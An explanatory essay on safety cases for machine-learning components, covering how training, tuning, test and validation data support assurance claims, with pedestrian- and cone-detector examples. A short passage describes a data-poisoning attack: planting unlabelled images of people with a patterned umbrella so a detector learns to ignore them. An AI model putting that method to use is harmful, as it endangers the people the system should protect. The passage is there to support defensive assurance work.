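# Confidence in training, test and validation data, and the safety arguments each supports

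## Safety cases, datasets and the two meanings of "validation"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write one to persuade someone, usually a regulator or customer, who must be able to check it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards or regulations require one.

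Some systems that now need a safety case contain machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Much of the safety case for these systems concerns data. Developers set a model's parameters with training data, measure the finished model with test data, and use validation data to check the model against the conditions of real use. Machine-learning engineers and safety engineers mean different things by "validation data". Regulators have noticed that data is difficult to assure. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an international trial of AI for spotting anomalies in nuclear plant data, in which participants named data assurance and explainability as the two major challenges.

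### Claim, argument, evidence, defeater

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, the international standard on systems assurance, defines assurance as good reason for confidence that a particular claim holds or will hold. A note to the definition, reproduced in an NCC Group slide presentation on safety cases (2026), says that assurance is always about a claim, so nobody can assure a dataset or a camera in the abstract. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, summarises the standard as requiring a true-or-false statement that puts limits on a clearly defined property. "The car is safe" does not meet that requirement, but "The car detects at least X% of pedestrians at marked crossings, by day and under street lighting" does once X is specified.

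The argument is the reasoning that links the claim to the evidence. Engineers usually split the claim into smaller claims until each is small enough to support with evidence such as a test result, a log of how the team collected its images, or a review by outside experts. They also write down the context (which roads, which speeds, which camera) and their assumptions, because the argument holds only in that context and under those assumptions.

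A defeater is a specific reason to doubt the claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. If the test images came from the same few streets as the training images, the test score may be accurate, but the step from that score to a claim about other streets is doubtful. If the people who labelled the images skipped pedestrians half hidden behind parked vans, the evidence itself is flawed. A video of the car driving through an occupied crossing counts against the claim directly, however good the evidence looked. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, advises teams to look for such negative evidence and treats finding none as a sign that they have not looked hard enough.

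### Why the burden moves onto data

Conventional software assurance assumes a complete written specification. An engineer can look up what a valve controller should do for any input and trace each requirement to the code. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains why learned systems lack such a specification. Nobody can write a rule that determines, for every possible image, whether it contains a person. If somebody could, Adelard points out, they could probably program the function directly, without machine learning. The written requirement is therefore only as specific as "identify a human within an image", and examples supply the rest of the specification.

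Paterson and colleagues write a training set as *n* pairs, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each *x* is an input such as an image and each *y* is its label, the answer that the team treats as correct. They assume that every label came from an unknown function, y = f(x). Learning means finding a function *h* that approximates *f*. In conventional software, *f* is the specification. Here the training examples replace it. If the labels are right, the examples give the team the values of *f* at only *n* points, in a space where a single high-definition video frame is a list of over six million numbers.

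Adelard concludes that the training data provides the specification. Dstl says more cautiously that training data partially expresses requirements, which seems better because safety engineers still have to write some requirements down. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which describes a University of York method for building safety cases around learned components, acknowledges that developers like being able to leave requirements implicit in the data. It still calls for concrete written requirements for rare events such as accidents, so that the team can develop and test against them.

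A programmer can fix a faulty rule by rewriting it, but a team that finds a fault in a learned model has to change the data or the learning algorithm. Either change can alter what the model does on every input, including those it used to get right. Adelard considers it effectively impossible to eliminate all the errors in such a component.

### A pedestrian detector, from first images to road trials

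One of Hawkins and colleagues' running examples is a car with a learned model that finds pedestrians in images from a forward-facing camera. Their requirement for the vehicle is that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. A developer cannot score a model against that requirement directly, so they translate it into measurable ones. In their example, the model must draw a box around each person that is no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. It must also locate the specified feature to within five pixels and identify the presence of anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must meet these requirements in all the lighting conditions the car will encounter, and whatever the person's pose.

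Suppose the team next collects images, starting from JAAD, an open dataset of road scenes with extensive pedestrian labels, and adding its own footage shot in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on country roads and by street lamp in town. People draw the boxes, following written rules for awkward cases. For example, Hawkins and colleagues suggest recording each pedestrian's position as the part of the body nearest the roadway, which matters a lot when a van hides half the body.

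Then the team divides the images. Most become training data, which the learning algorithm uses to set the model's parameters. A smaller share becomes tuning data. The team trains a dozen versions of the model, runs each on the tuning data, and uses the results to decide how large the network should be, when to stop training, and how high the model's confidence score must be before it reports a person. (With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer people but brakes for more shadows.) The remaining images are the test data, which the team doesn't use until it has a finished model to measure. Some of these should be deliberately difficult, with fog, low light and partly hidden people all at once, since an ordinary sample of driving would hardly ever contain such combinations.

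Finally, the car goes out with a safety driver in the towns where the manufacturer plans to sell it. The recorder keeps the video, the model's bounding boxes, the car's speed, the weather, and every moment at which the driver took over. This is validation data, and at first nobody has labelled the pedestrians in it. The log shows the driver's interventions immediately, but somebody has to watch the video to find a pedestrian whom the model missed and who happened to wait at the kerb.

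### Two meanings of "validation"

Safety engineers distinguish verification from validation. Dstl gives the usual definitions, in which verification means checking a system against its specification and validation means checking it against the user's need. In machine learning, a "validation set" is what the previous example called tuning data, and it is not used to check the system against the user's need.

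The European Union's AI Act gives the machine-learning sense of "validation" legal force in its definitions, which are on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The table shows the Act's wording alongside the others.

| Usage | Training data | Validation data | Test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning in general | Sets the model's parameters | Guides tuning and the choice between versions | Measures the finished model | No standard dataset of this name |
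| AMLAS, in Hawkins and colleagues and Paterson and colleagues | Part of "development data" | Also part of "development data" | "Internal test data", with which developers assess candidate models | Independent and deliberately challenging; developers do not see it, and it meets the model only once they judge the model fit for release |
| Adelard | Representative data from which the model converges on a solution | A sample for checking performance during training, possibly a random subset of the training data | Independent data for testing performance; may concentrate on issues of concern | No definition |
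| EU AI Act, from the European Commission | Fits the system's learnable parameters | Evaluates the trained system and tunes its non-learnable parameters and learning process | Gives an independent evaluation, to confirm expected performance before the system goes on the market or into service | No definition |

In all four rows, "validation data" has the tuning sense, but the same documents also use "validation" in the engineering sense. Hawkins and colleagues put the machine-learning validation set inside their development data, but they also include an activity called "Validate ML Safety Requirements", in which experts or simulations check the requirements against what the system is for. Adelard defines validation data as a check during training, but elsewhere refers to the "verification and validation" of the trained model, and in one passage lists the datasets for supervised learning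 as those for "training, verification and testing". A reader therefore cannot tell from a source's field which sense is meant.

Suppose a safety case for the pedestrian detector states that the team validated the model on 10,000 images. If those were tuning images, the team picked this version because it did well on them, so its score overstates how well it would do on new images. A regulator who reads "validated" in the engineering sense will take the statement as evidence that the detector works on the road, which the images were not meant to provide.

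From here on, "tuning data" means the examples developers use to choose settings and compare versions, and "validation data" means data from the conditions of intended use, gathered to check that the system does the job people need it for. The closest thing to validation data in the EU AI Act is "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation, partly to gather reliable and robust data.

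"Test data" covers the verification data of AMLAS, since both are labelled examples used to measure a finished model and kept out of its development. The internal test data of AMLAS is a borderline case. Developers do not fit parameters to it, but they use it to choose between candidate models, and they start another round of development when the candidates fail. After a few rounds it is in effect tuning data, and a safety case should treat it as such.

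### Three questions about any dataset

Adelard proposes three principles for justifying a dataset in a safety case: relevance (whether the data is about the right thing), integrity (whether it can be trusted), and sufficiency and completeness (whether there is enough of it). Adelard notes that engineers have long faced the same problem when defending the use of past operating records as evidence for a safety claim.

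*Relevance* means that the data matches the intended application. Aerial photographs of pedestrians are no use for a system whose camera sits behind a windscreen. JAAD shows a wide range of poses but, as Hawkins and colleagues observe, a limited range of crossing types, so a team that relies on it has to justify that limitation for the roads where its system will operate. Data can also lose relevance when the application changes, even if its quality does not. ONR, reporting the findings of a trial of AI regulation in the nuclear sector, advises operators who move an AI system to a new operation or phase to assume that the existing training data is no longer adequate.

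*Integrity* covers security as well as wrong labels and missing features. Dstl warns that an adversary who alters only a small amount of the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that changes the model's behaviour in very specific circumstances and is therefore hard to spot. An everyday integrity problem for the pedestrian detector is inconsistent labelling. One labeller draws the box round the visible half of a person, another draws it round where the whole body must be, and the model learns from both.

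*Sufficiency and completeness* concern whether there is enough data to learn from and to check with, and whether it covers the conditions the system will meet. The number of combinations to cover grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues count 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 for a road-sign classifier with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, without including glare or a dirty lens. Teams also cannot practicably collect data for some of the most important combinations, such as small children crossing in front of fast cars. Adelard accepts that most training sets will not contain every event the system will experience.

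Relevance and sufficiency can conflict. A system's operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in the place where it is used. A team can use a dataset that mirrors this profile to estimate how the model will do on an ordinary day, but the dataset will contain almost no emergencies. Adelard therefore allows a team to over-represent dangerous cases, for example by training a leak monitor on more leaks than the plant will ever have. Paterson and colleagues go further for verification data, which they think must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete. That seems right for a dataset meant to find failures, but a score on it no longer estimates how often the detector fails on the road. A team has to ask the three questions of each dataset separately, with a particular claim in mind. Adelard lists how to do this for training and test data as a subject for further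 research.

### Good data and a doubtful claim

A dataset can do well on all three questions and still not support the safety claim. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a model meets its safety requirements. They ask only that the data be good enough for a team to build a model that does.

The Fraunhofer paper *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adopts an approach that helps keep the two kinds of confidence apart. It separates the safety argument, which links claims, context and evidence, from a second argument about why anyone should believe those links. Doubt can enter through the context (is the description of the roads correct?), the evidence (are the test results valid?) or the inference (do the results, if valid, imply the claim?). The doubts that remain are called assurance deficits, which are gaps in what the team knows.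 A deficit becomes a defeater when someone can say what is wrong. Better data helps with the evidence and sometimes with the context, but it does much less for the inference.

The accuracy figure of 0.93 shows how the inference can fail. Suppose the team scores the detector frame by frame, the labels are flawless, and each pedestrian appears in the same number of frames. A detector that misses everybody in a scattered 7% of frames scores 0.93, and so does one that detects 93 of every 100 pedestrians in every frame but never detects the other seven. The claim that the car stops for pedestrians is plausible for the first detector, because it detects each person again a fraction of a second later, but false for the second. Better labels would not reveal this difference, so someone has to check how the errors are distributed across pedestrians and frames.

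Conversely, if the car has a radar that detects obstacles without any learned component, the safety case depends less on the camera, and Hawkins and colleagues say the requirements on the learned component should reflect this. Confidence in the claim can then exceed what the camera's data could support alone.

Dstl distinguishes process-based assurance, which draws confidence from how a team developed something, from product-based assurance, which draws it from examining the finished item. Training data belongs mostly with process-based assurance, and test and validation data with product-based assurance.

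| Kind of data | Argument it supports | Doubt that most threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The team built the detector from examples that express what it should do | The examples leave out, or mislabel, something that matters on the road |
| Tuning data | The team had good reason to choose this version over the others | The score flatters the version that the team chose |
| Test data | The finished detector performs at a stated level on examples new to it | The test images share the gaps and labelling errors of the training images |
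| Validation data | The detector does its job where people will use it | Misses go unrecorded, or the trials were too short to meet the dangerous cases |

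## Training data: arguments from how the system was built

An argument from training data has four steps. First, the examples express what the system should do. Second, the team collected and labelled them by a sound process, so their labels and coverage deserve trust. Third, a learning algorithm fitted the model to those examples. Fourth, the model is therefore more likely to behave as required than one built from worse or unchecked examples.

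This argument provides indirect evidence, because it doesn't rely on observing the model's behaviour. It is also limited because the same data can produce different models. Adelard notes that even the order of the training examples can significantly affect the result. Paterson and colleagues expect a team to train many distinct candidate models, because learning involves chance. Any argument for the quality of the training data therefore applies equally to the model the team releases and the candidates it rejects.

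### Training data as low-level requirements

Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, defend the first step by comparing learned components with aircraft software. Engineers of conventional safety-related software write high-level requirements, which state what the design must do, and break them down into low-level requirements, which specify how to do it, often in pseudocode or formulae. A learned component has high-level requirements, but nobody writes the low-level ones, so Banks and Ashmore propose treating the training data as an abstract form of them. They take the properties that low-level requirements must have under DO-178C, a key safety document for aircraft software, and work out what must be true of the data to serve the same purpose. This gives them nine areas in which a team needs confidence.

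Their example is a fictional uncrewed aircraft that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip, where the usual switch on the wheels would not work. A neural network uses readings from accelerometers, a laser altimeter and an airspeed sensor to classify the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed.

| The training data… | Matching property in DO-178C | In the landing example |
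|---|---|---|
| Relates to the intent of the high-level requirements | Traceable; algorithmically correct | Easy to show for recorded landings, apart from odd outliers; for synthetic ones, someone must know both the aircraft and the data generator in detail |
| Does not contain bias | Algorithmically correct | The team can record landings in only some conditions, and a generator built on those recordings amplifies the gap |
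| Is sufficient | Compliant with high-level requirements | Where data is sparse, the operator may have to restrict flying until more arrives |
| Is syntactically and semantically correct | Accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct | Simple tools can check formats and ranges; checking meaning is harder and includes tests for tampering |
| Addresses normal and robustness behaviours | Compliant with high-level requirements | Some landings include a failed sensor, such as an altimeter stuck at 100 feet |
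| Is self-consistent | Accurate and consistent | Near-identical readings should not carry different labels without an explanation |
| Conforms to standards | Conforming to standards | As in conventional software |
| Is compatible with the target computer | Compatible with the target computer | As in conventional software |
| Is verifiable | Verifiable | As in conventional software, though direct verification may be impossible |

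Training data may not be self-consistent even when every label is correct. In a very smooth landing on a wet surface, the accelerometers register almost nothing and stray reflections may make the altimeter read high. The readings then look like those from flight, but the correct label is "landing". Relabelling cannot fix this, so the team may have to add another sensor to tell the two situations apart. The pedestrian detector has the same problem when a distant person and a distant post produce the same dozen pixels.

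Banks and Ashmore observe that every DO-178C property maps to at least one of their areas, and take this to suggest that the areas are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. The mapping instead supports the claim that the list leaves out nothing in DO-178C. Going by the mapping alone, a team could drop freedom from bias and still cover every property, since two other areas also map to algorithmic correctness. The case for checking bias comes from the landing example, which shows how a limited set of recordings would mislead the network.

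### Four requirements on the pedestrian images

The AMLAS method turns this general idea into requirements that a team can check. Hawkins and colleagues ask for requirements on the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Paterson and colleagues work through all four for a car that must recognise British stop signs, and their example transfers fairly easily to recognising pedestrians.

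To keep the pedestrian images relevant, a team might require each one to represent what the car's own camera will record. In the stop-sign example, the images came from a different camera, so Paterson and colleagues cite its comparable performance and identical resolution as evidence. The images also came from Germany, so the team has to find and remove those showing signs that Britain does not use. A team using German footage of pedestrians would face a less obvious mismatch. Germans drive on the right, so a person stepping off the nearer kerb enters the picture from the right, rather than from the left as in Britain.

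To show completeness, a team lists the conditions that matter and checks that the data covers them. The stop-sign list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. The team tags each image with its level on every factor, then counts the images. In the example, the count revealed too few images with heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. A team working on pedestrian detection would replace damage with pose and perhaps clothing. The count shows which listed conditions lack data, but it can't show that the list is right. If nobody listed umbrellas, for example, the count won't reveal that the data lacks them. Hawkins and colleagues also want teams to justify how they divide continuous quantities into levels, since dusk can easily fall between "cloud" and "street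 lighting".

An accuracy requirement limits how far labels may stray from the truth. The stop-sign team requires each box to contain the whole sign, even when something hides part of it, and offers two pieces of evidence: it trained the labellers, and it checked a random sample of their boxes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest other evidence, such as requiring at least three people to agree on a label, or using several sources of data so that one faulty instrument cannot skew everything. For the pedestrian detector, that could mean three labellers for every distant figure and footage from more than one camera. (How labellers reach agreement, and how often they are wrong together, is a large subject of its own.)

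Balance concerns how many examples there are of each kind. Paterson and colleagues require equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code. Their data contained few warnings about particular kinds of wildlife, so the team merged these into a single class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs. Merging balances the classes but changes the task, because the detector can no longer tell one wildlife sign from another. This hardly matters for stop signs, but it would be a problem if a team building a pedestrian detector merged children with adults and then needed the car to leave children more room.

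A dataset can be balanced by class but unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Doctors would use it for both sexes, but 93.6% of its training data came from men. Similarly, a pedestrian dataset could have equal numbers of images with and without people, while nearly all of those people are adults walking in daylight.

### How the data argument joins the safety case

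AMLAS provides a standard pattern for arguing from these requirements. The top claim, that the data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient, is supported by two others. The first is that data meeting the data requirements would be good enough for a team to build a model that meets its safety requirements. The evidence for this is a justification report, typically based on expert review and statistical analysis. The second is that the data meets the data requirements, which the team argues separately for each type of requirement, using the kinds of check described above. A log of every decision in collecting, processing and adding to the data provides the context.

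In the main safety argument, Hawkins and colleagues use verification results to support the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements, and they name the datasets as part of that claim's context. The data argument attaches to this context rather than serving as a premise of the main argument. They call the point of attachment an assurance claim point, a place where a reader may reasonably ask why something in the safety case should be trusted. If the data argument fails, there is one less reason to trust the process that produced the detector, but this doesn't prove that the detector misses pedestrians. Since the pattern also covers verification data, the failure may undermine the test results too.

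The first supporting claim is also weaker than it looks, because it could be true even if only one in fifty training runs on the dataset produced a good detector.

### Real, purchased and simulated data

Adelard compares three sources of data. Real data from the intended application gives the greatest confidence that the examples are representative, but teams can rarely get enough of it, especially for faults and emergencies, when people often rely most on the system.

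Commercial and open-source datasets are larger and more varied because their makers usually combine many sources. Their mix of situations is unlikely to match the application, so a team may have to select a subset. The team can analyse the differences more easily if the supplier discloses the data's sources, but not every supplier does.

A simulator can produce as many examples as a team wants, including children running into the road. But every simulator simplifies the world, and nobody can predict how small changes in the data affect the finished model. Adelard therefore thinks that it will be hard to build confidence in a model trained on simulated data alone, and that simulation is better used to repair known weaknesses in other data. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in safety-argument templates that Adelard produced for Dstl, describe possible flaws in simulated scenes, such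 as blocky figures, moving trees and pedestrians who run impossibly fast. A detector trained on such scenes may learn to rely on these flaws.

The comparison leaves out data that the team never handles. Most commercial developers start from a model that someone else has trained, then train it further on their own examples. Paterson and colleagues do this in their example, starting from a network used in an autonomous truck. The earlier training data also shaped the final model, so a data argument that covers only the team's own images is incomplete. Adelard warns that the origin of the earlier data is often unknown, but still accepts the use of pre-trained models for lower-hazard applications if the team knows enough about that data to show that it is relevant.

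### Rare hazards and the operational profile

Adelard's advice to over-represent dangerous cases in training data has a drawback. If a child steps out from between parked cars in one of every 10,000 frames of ordinary driving, a model trained on a faithful sample could miss every such child and still be right 99.99% of the time, so training does little to teach it to detect them. The team therefore raises the share of such frames in the training data to one in ten, which is 1,000 times their rate in ordinary driving.

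Suppose the camera records an ambiguous shape that is 100 times more likely to appear when a child is there than when no child is. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by 100. On the road, odds of 1 to 9,999 become roughly 1 to 100, so the chance that the shape is a child is about 1%. At the training set's frequencies, odds of 1 to 9 become about 11 to 1, a chance of 92%. A model that has learned those frequencies will be almost certain that the shape is a child, when on the road it is usually a shadow. If the car brakes hard each time, the needless stops raise the risk of a collision from behind.

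The team inflated the odds of a child by a known factor (about 1,100 here), so in principle it can divide the model's odds by that factor and then decide what chance of a child justifies braking. A 1% chance may well justify slowing down. But the correction works only if the model's confidence scores behave like probabilities, and Adelard sees little evidence that such scores do. The team will therefore have to measure false alarms on images that follow the operational profile.

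Bloomfield and colleagues also accept over-representing unusual events, but they want training data to match the real environment in other respects, such as weather, background noise and the mix of men and women. A team can do both if it is careful. If all the extra images of children come from one test track in July, the model may learn to associate children with dry tarmac and long shadows.

### Reasons to doubt the data

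For a learned sensor, Bloomfield and colleagues ask a team to show that the training data is plentiful and diverse enough, has been validated, and contains the relevant features. They list four defeaters: tuning data that does not match the application, unaddressed biases, poisoning (deliberate corruption of the dataset), and irrelevant features that dominate the algorithm.

A mismatch in the tuning data is easy to overlook because the training images may be fine. If the team chooses among its dozen versions using images from Munich, it will pick the version that does best there, which may not be the best one for Leeds. The templates suggest comparing how features are distributed in the different datasets and justifying how the team acquired them. They also suggest adding data if diversity is lacking, as long as training can still converge on a solution.

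Irrelevant features are a different kind of problem, because nobody can rule them out by inspecting the data. Adelard describes a medical model that should learn to find anomalies in X-ray images but instead learns to spot the name of the hospital that sent in most of the positive cases. This could happen even if every image and label were correct. Similarly, if most people in the pedestrian data are standing near painted crossings, the detector might come to rely on the stripes. An engineer can see from the data that people and stripes occur together, but has to test the model on people without stripes and stripes without people to find out whether it relies on the stripes. The argument from training data therefore depends on testing to address irrelevant features.

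### Label errors that average out, and errors that the model learns

Some wrong labels do little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on image collections in which wrong labels greatly outnumbered right ones. When they added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the networks still classified more than 90% of test images correctly.

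Counting the labels helps explain this. If random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, about ten of the 100 labels added for a handwritten 7 will be "7" by chance. With the genuine label, that makes about 11 labels of "7", against about ten for each other digit. Nearly nine in ten labels are wrong, but "7" is still the most common, so a network that matches the label frequencies will choose it.

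Rolnick and colleagues found that the network needs considerably more data as the number of wrong labels per correct label grows. The network still learned when the wrong labels favoured classes that are easy to confuse, so some systematic error is tolerable too. The counting argument may explain this, since such a bias does little damage until a wrong label outnumbers the right one for some recognisable kind of image. The result is old and comes from digit recognition, a task far simpler than driving, and accuracy a little above 90% could still mean misreading almost one digit in ten.

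For the pedestrian detector, suppose the training images contain 100,000 people and the labellers miss 5,000. If the misses are random, 95% of the people in every kind of scene have a box, and the model learns to detect people in all of them. Suppose instead that 6,000 of the people are half hidden behind parked vans and that all 5,000 misses are among them. Only one in six of those people now has a box, so a model that matches the labels will assign about a 17% chance to a person there and usually detect nothing. A random check of the labels would find the same 5% error rate in both cases. The team can distinguish the cases only by sorting the errors by type of scene, and the log of labelling decisions can help if it records who labelled what and under which rules.

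Random errors can also cause harm, because the remedy is more data, which teams can't get for rare hazards. Suppose each label has a 20% chance of being wrong and the model follows the majority label. The majority is almost certain to be right with 500 examples of a situation, but is wrong about 6% of the time with five.

An attacker who poisons the data can produce the concentrated kind of error on purpose. For example, the attacker might plant 50 images, among 100,000, of people carrying an umbrella with a particular pattern, and leave all those people unlabelled. Whether 50 are enough depends on the model and the training, but every example of that umbrella would train the model not to detect the person carrying it. The overall label error rate would barely change, and a reviewer who checked 300 images at random would miss all 50 about 86% of the time. The tolerance to label errors that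 Rolnick and colleagues measured is no defence against this attack, because their wrong labels were spread across the data.

Banks and Ashmore recommend managing safety-related data carefully, and think tools designed to detect poisoning could strengthen the argument. Neither measure helps with a backdoor already in a model that someone else trained, a possibility Adelard raises.

### From good data to a good model

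The last step of the argument is to show that requirements on the data and the learning algorithm are sufficient to meet the requirements on the component. This step remains doubtful even with clean labels and no attacker. Adelard expects it to be challenging, if not impossible, because nobody understands well enough how the data and the algorithm interact to produce the model's behaviour. AMLAS relies on the justification report for this step. Expert reviewers can catch an obviously missing data requirement, but Adelard objects that they lack a theory for judging when the requirements are sufficient.

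AMLAS can partly avoid the objection because it claims only that an adequate model is possible. A team that has built a model that meets its requirements has shown that one was possible. But the evidence then comes from measuring the model, and the quality of the data explains why the model succeeded without establishing that it did. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data*, a page of guidance from the University of York, also relies partly on measuring the model. Its objective is to train on data that sufficiently represents the operating environment, and it also calls for assurance that the model has not fitted the training examples too closely. A team shows this by comparing performance on the training data with performance on test data, so part of the evidence that the training data was sufficient has to come from other data.

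Bloomfield and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a problem of tracing requirements. An engineer can trace a requirement about half-hidden pedestrians to the training images and test cases that include them, but usually not to the part of the network that handles them. Engineers can show that the network works on particular examples without establishing that it works in general. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that evidence from development might supply a prior belief about the sensor, which trials then confirm or revise.

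How strong that prior should be depends on whether the evidence is favourable or unfavourable. If no training image contains a wheelchair user, the team has a specific reason to doubt the detector around wheelchair users, and excellent labelling elsewhere doesn't remove it. Having thousands of images of wheelchair users would remove that reason, but the team still wouldn't know how often the detector will miss one.

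## Test data: arguments from measured performance

A team measures how often the detector misses people, including wheelchair users, by running it on labelled images that played no part in its development and counting the misses. The argument from test data uses this count to conclude, with a stated level of confidence, that the failure rate on the road is below a certain bound. The argument requires that the team tested the finished model on examples new to it, and that these examples represent the inputs that matter.

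The argument holds only if the test images are independent of the training images, correctly labelled and representative of the intended use, and the metric counts the failures that lead to harm. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) derives the first three conditions from the statistical idea of a random sample. The fourth is separate because a team could sample and label the images perfectly and still choose a metric that misses harmful failures.

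### How many passes support a bound

Suppose the detector fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants n to be large enough that a detector with failure probability p would have only a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. A detector that fails more often than p would be even less likely to pass. For p = 1 in 10,000 the exact answer is 29,956, so the team needs about 30,000 correctly labelled cases and no failures. The labels have to be very accurate, because if one in 1,000 is wrong, 30 cases have wrong answers, ten times the number of failures that a detector with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce on average.

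The 95% describes the test procedure, which a detector with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass only one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this detector's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because that probability also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. If the team retrains the detector to fix the failure, it has a new model and has to start counting again. Each new attempt is also another chance to pass by luck. If a team builds ten detectors, each with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, and tests each on 30,000 fresh cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, so a safety case that includes only the successful test overstates the evidence.

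### An interval for a cone detector

Most real test results include failures. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) uses a learned detector of traffic cones, part of a driving function for motorway roadworks. The detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones and missed 106. Its recall, the share of real objects it found, was therefore 95.66%, and its miss rate was 4.34%.

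If each cone is an independent trial, the usual approximate 95% interval for the miss rate is

4.34% ± 1.96 × √(0.0434 × 0.9566 / 2,440) = 4.34% ± 0.81%

or about 3.5% to 5.2%. Wilson's formula, which works better when misses are rare, gives 3.6% to 5.2%. Testing on more cones would narrow this interval, but probably around a value near 4%. More test data can't bring this detector under a bound of 1 in 10,000.

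Herd and Heinemann express the same counts in subjective logic, a way of calculating with opinions that keeps evidence against a statement separate from a lack of evidence. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones, an opinion has three parts:

- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1. W is usually 2, and it controls how fast uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. The cone counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The base rate is the probability to assume when there is no evidence, here 0.5. Together these four numbers correspond to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each detection rate is. For the cones its parameters are 2,335 and 107, and the middle 95% of the curve covers miss rates from 3.6% to 5.2%,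 so at this point subjective logic adds nothing to the ordinary interval.

The belief of 0.9558 applies to the statement "the detector will find the next cone", but it could easily be misread as a 96% belief that the detector is good enough. If the requirement were a recall of 99%, the same counts would be strong evidence that the detector fails to meet it.

Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty by hand, because the team may not know enough about the quality of the dataset. They give no rule for choosing the amount, which can greatly change the result. Suppose a team raises the uncertainty to 0.10 and shrinks belief and disbelief in proportion. With W = 2, this is as if the team had observed only 18 cones instead of 2,440. The expected miss rate rises from 4.4% to 8.9%, because the extra uncertainty moves it towards the base rate, and the interval widens to between 1% and 24%.

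Reporting the wider interval is more honest than reporting 3.6% to 5.2% for a dataset that nobody has checked. But no evidence supports the figure of 0.10, and the wider interval doesn't identify what might be wrong with the data. If the labellers overlooked the same distant cones as the detector, the true miss rate is higher than the measured one. A team that suspects this would do better to relabel a sample of distant cones than to widen the interval.

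### Frames that are not separate trials

Video makes it easy to collect a large number of test images that contain few independent trials. Suppose the pedestrian detector passes on 30,000 frames, which show 1,000 people in 30 frames each. If the detector either finds each person in all 30 frames or misses them in all 30, the team has only 1,000 trials. The bound is then 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times weaker than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent frames would give.

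In real footage, the results for different frames of the same person are usually partly correlated. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same person. If the 2,440 cones had come in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would be equivalent to about 232 independent cones, and the interval for the miss rate would run from 2.4% to 7.8%.

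The same problem affects the second half of the cone study, in which Herd and Heinemann update their opinion while a simulated car drives past roadworks. The simulator supplies the true positions of the cones. In each window of ten frames, they count a frame against the detector if it misses at least half of the cones in range. Windows without such frames raise belief gradually. Such a frame lowers it immediately, and by more than an ordinary statistical update would, to give a prompt warning. They assume that the windows are independent and leave the correlation between them to future work. A lorry that hides the cones in one window will often still hide them in the next, so confidence can rise or fall faster than the evidence justifies.

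For pedestrians, a team can avoid most of the problem by scoring each person once, according to whether the detector found them while the car still had room to brake. This score also reflects the risk of harm more directly. It leaves far fewer trials, but the larger count treated repeated observations of the same person as independent.

### Leakage and repeated use

Leakage means that information about the test examples reaches the model during development. If a team shuffles its video frames and divides them at random, a test frame may have been taken a fraction of a second after a training frame. Suppose a fifth of the test images are near-copies of training images, and the detector misses 1% of the people in them but 8% of the people in new images. The measured miss rate is then 6.6%, and with 2,440 people the interval runs from 5.7% to 7.7%, which excludes the true figure of 8%. Dividing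 the data by journey or town instead of by frame removes the near-copies.

An experiment with traffic lights, reviewed by Bloomfield and colleagues, shows how much a test score can depend on how closely the training data resembles the test data. Researchers trained the object detector YOLO on footage from San Diego and tested it on footage from the same collection. They also trained some versions on another of the collection's test sequences, and some on footage from Paris. The extra San Diego sequence clearly improved the results, while the Paris footage had a smaller and less certain effect. The researchers did not train on the test images themselves. If material from the same collection helps this much, near-copies of the test images should help at least as much, and neither gain would carry over to a car in another city.

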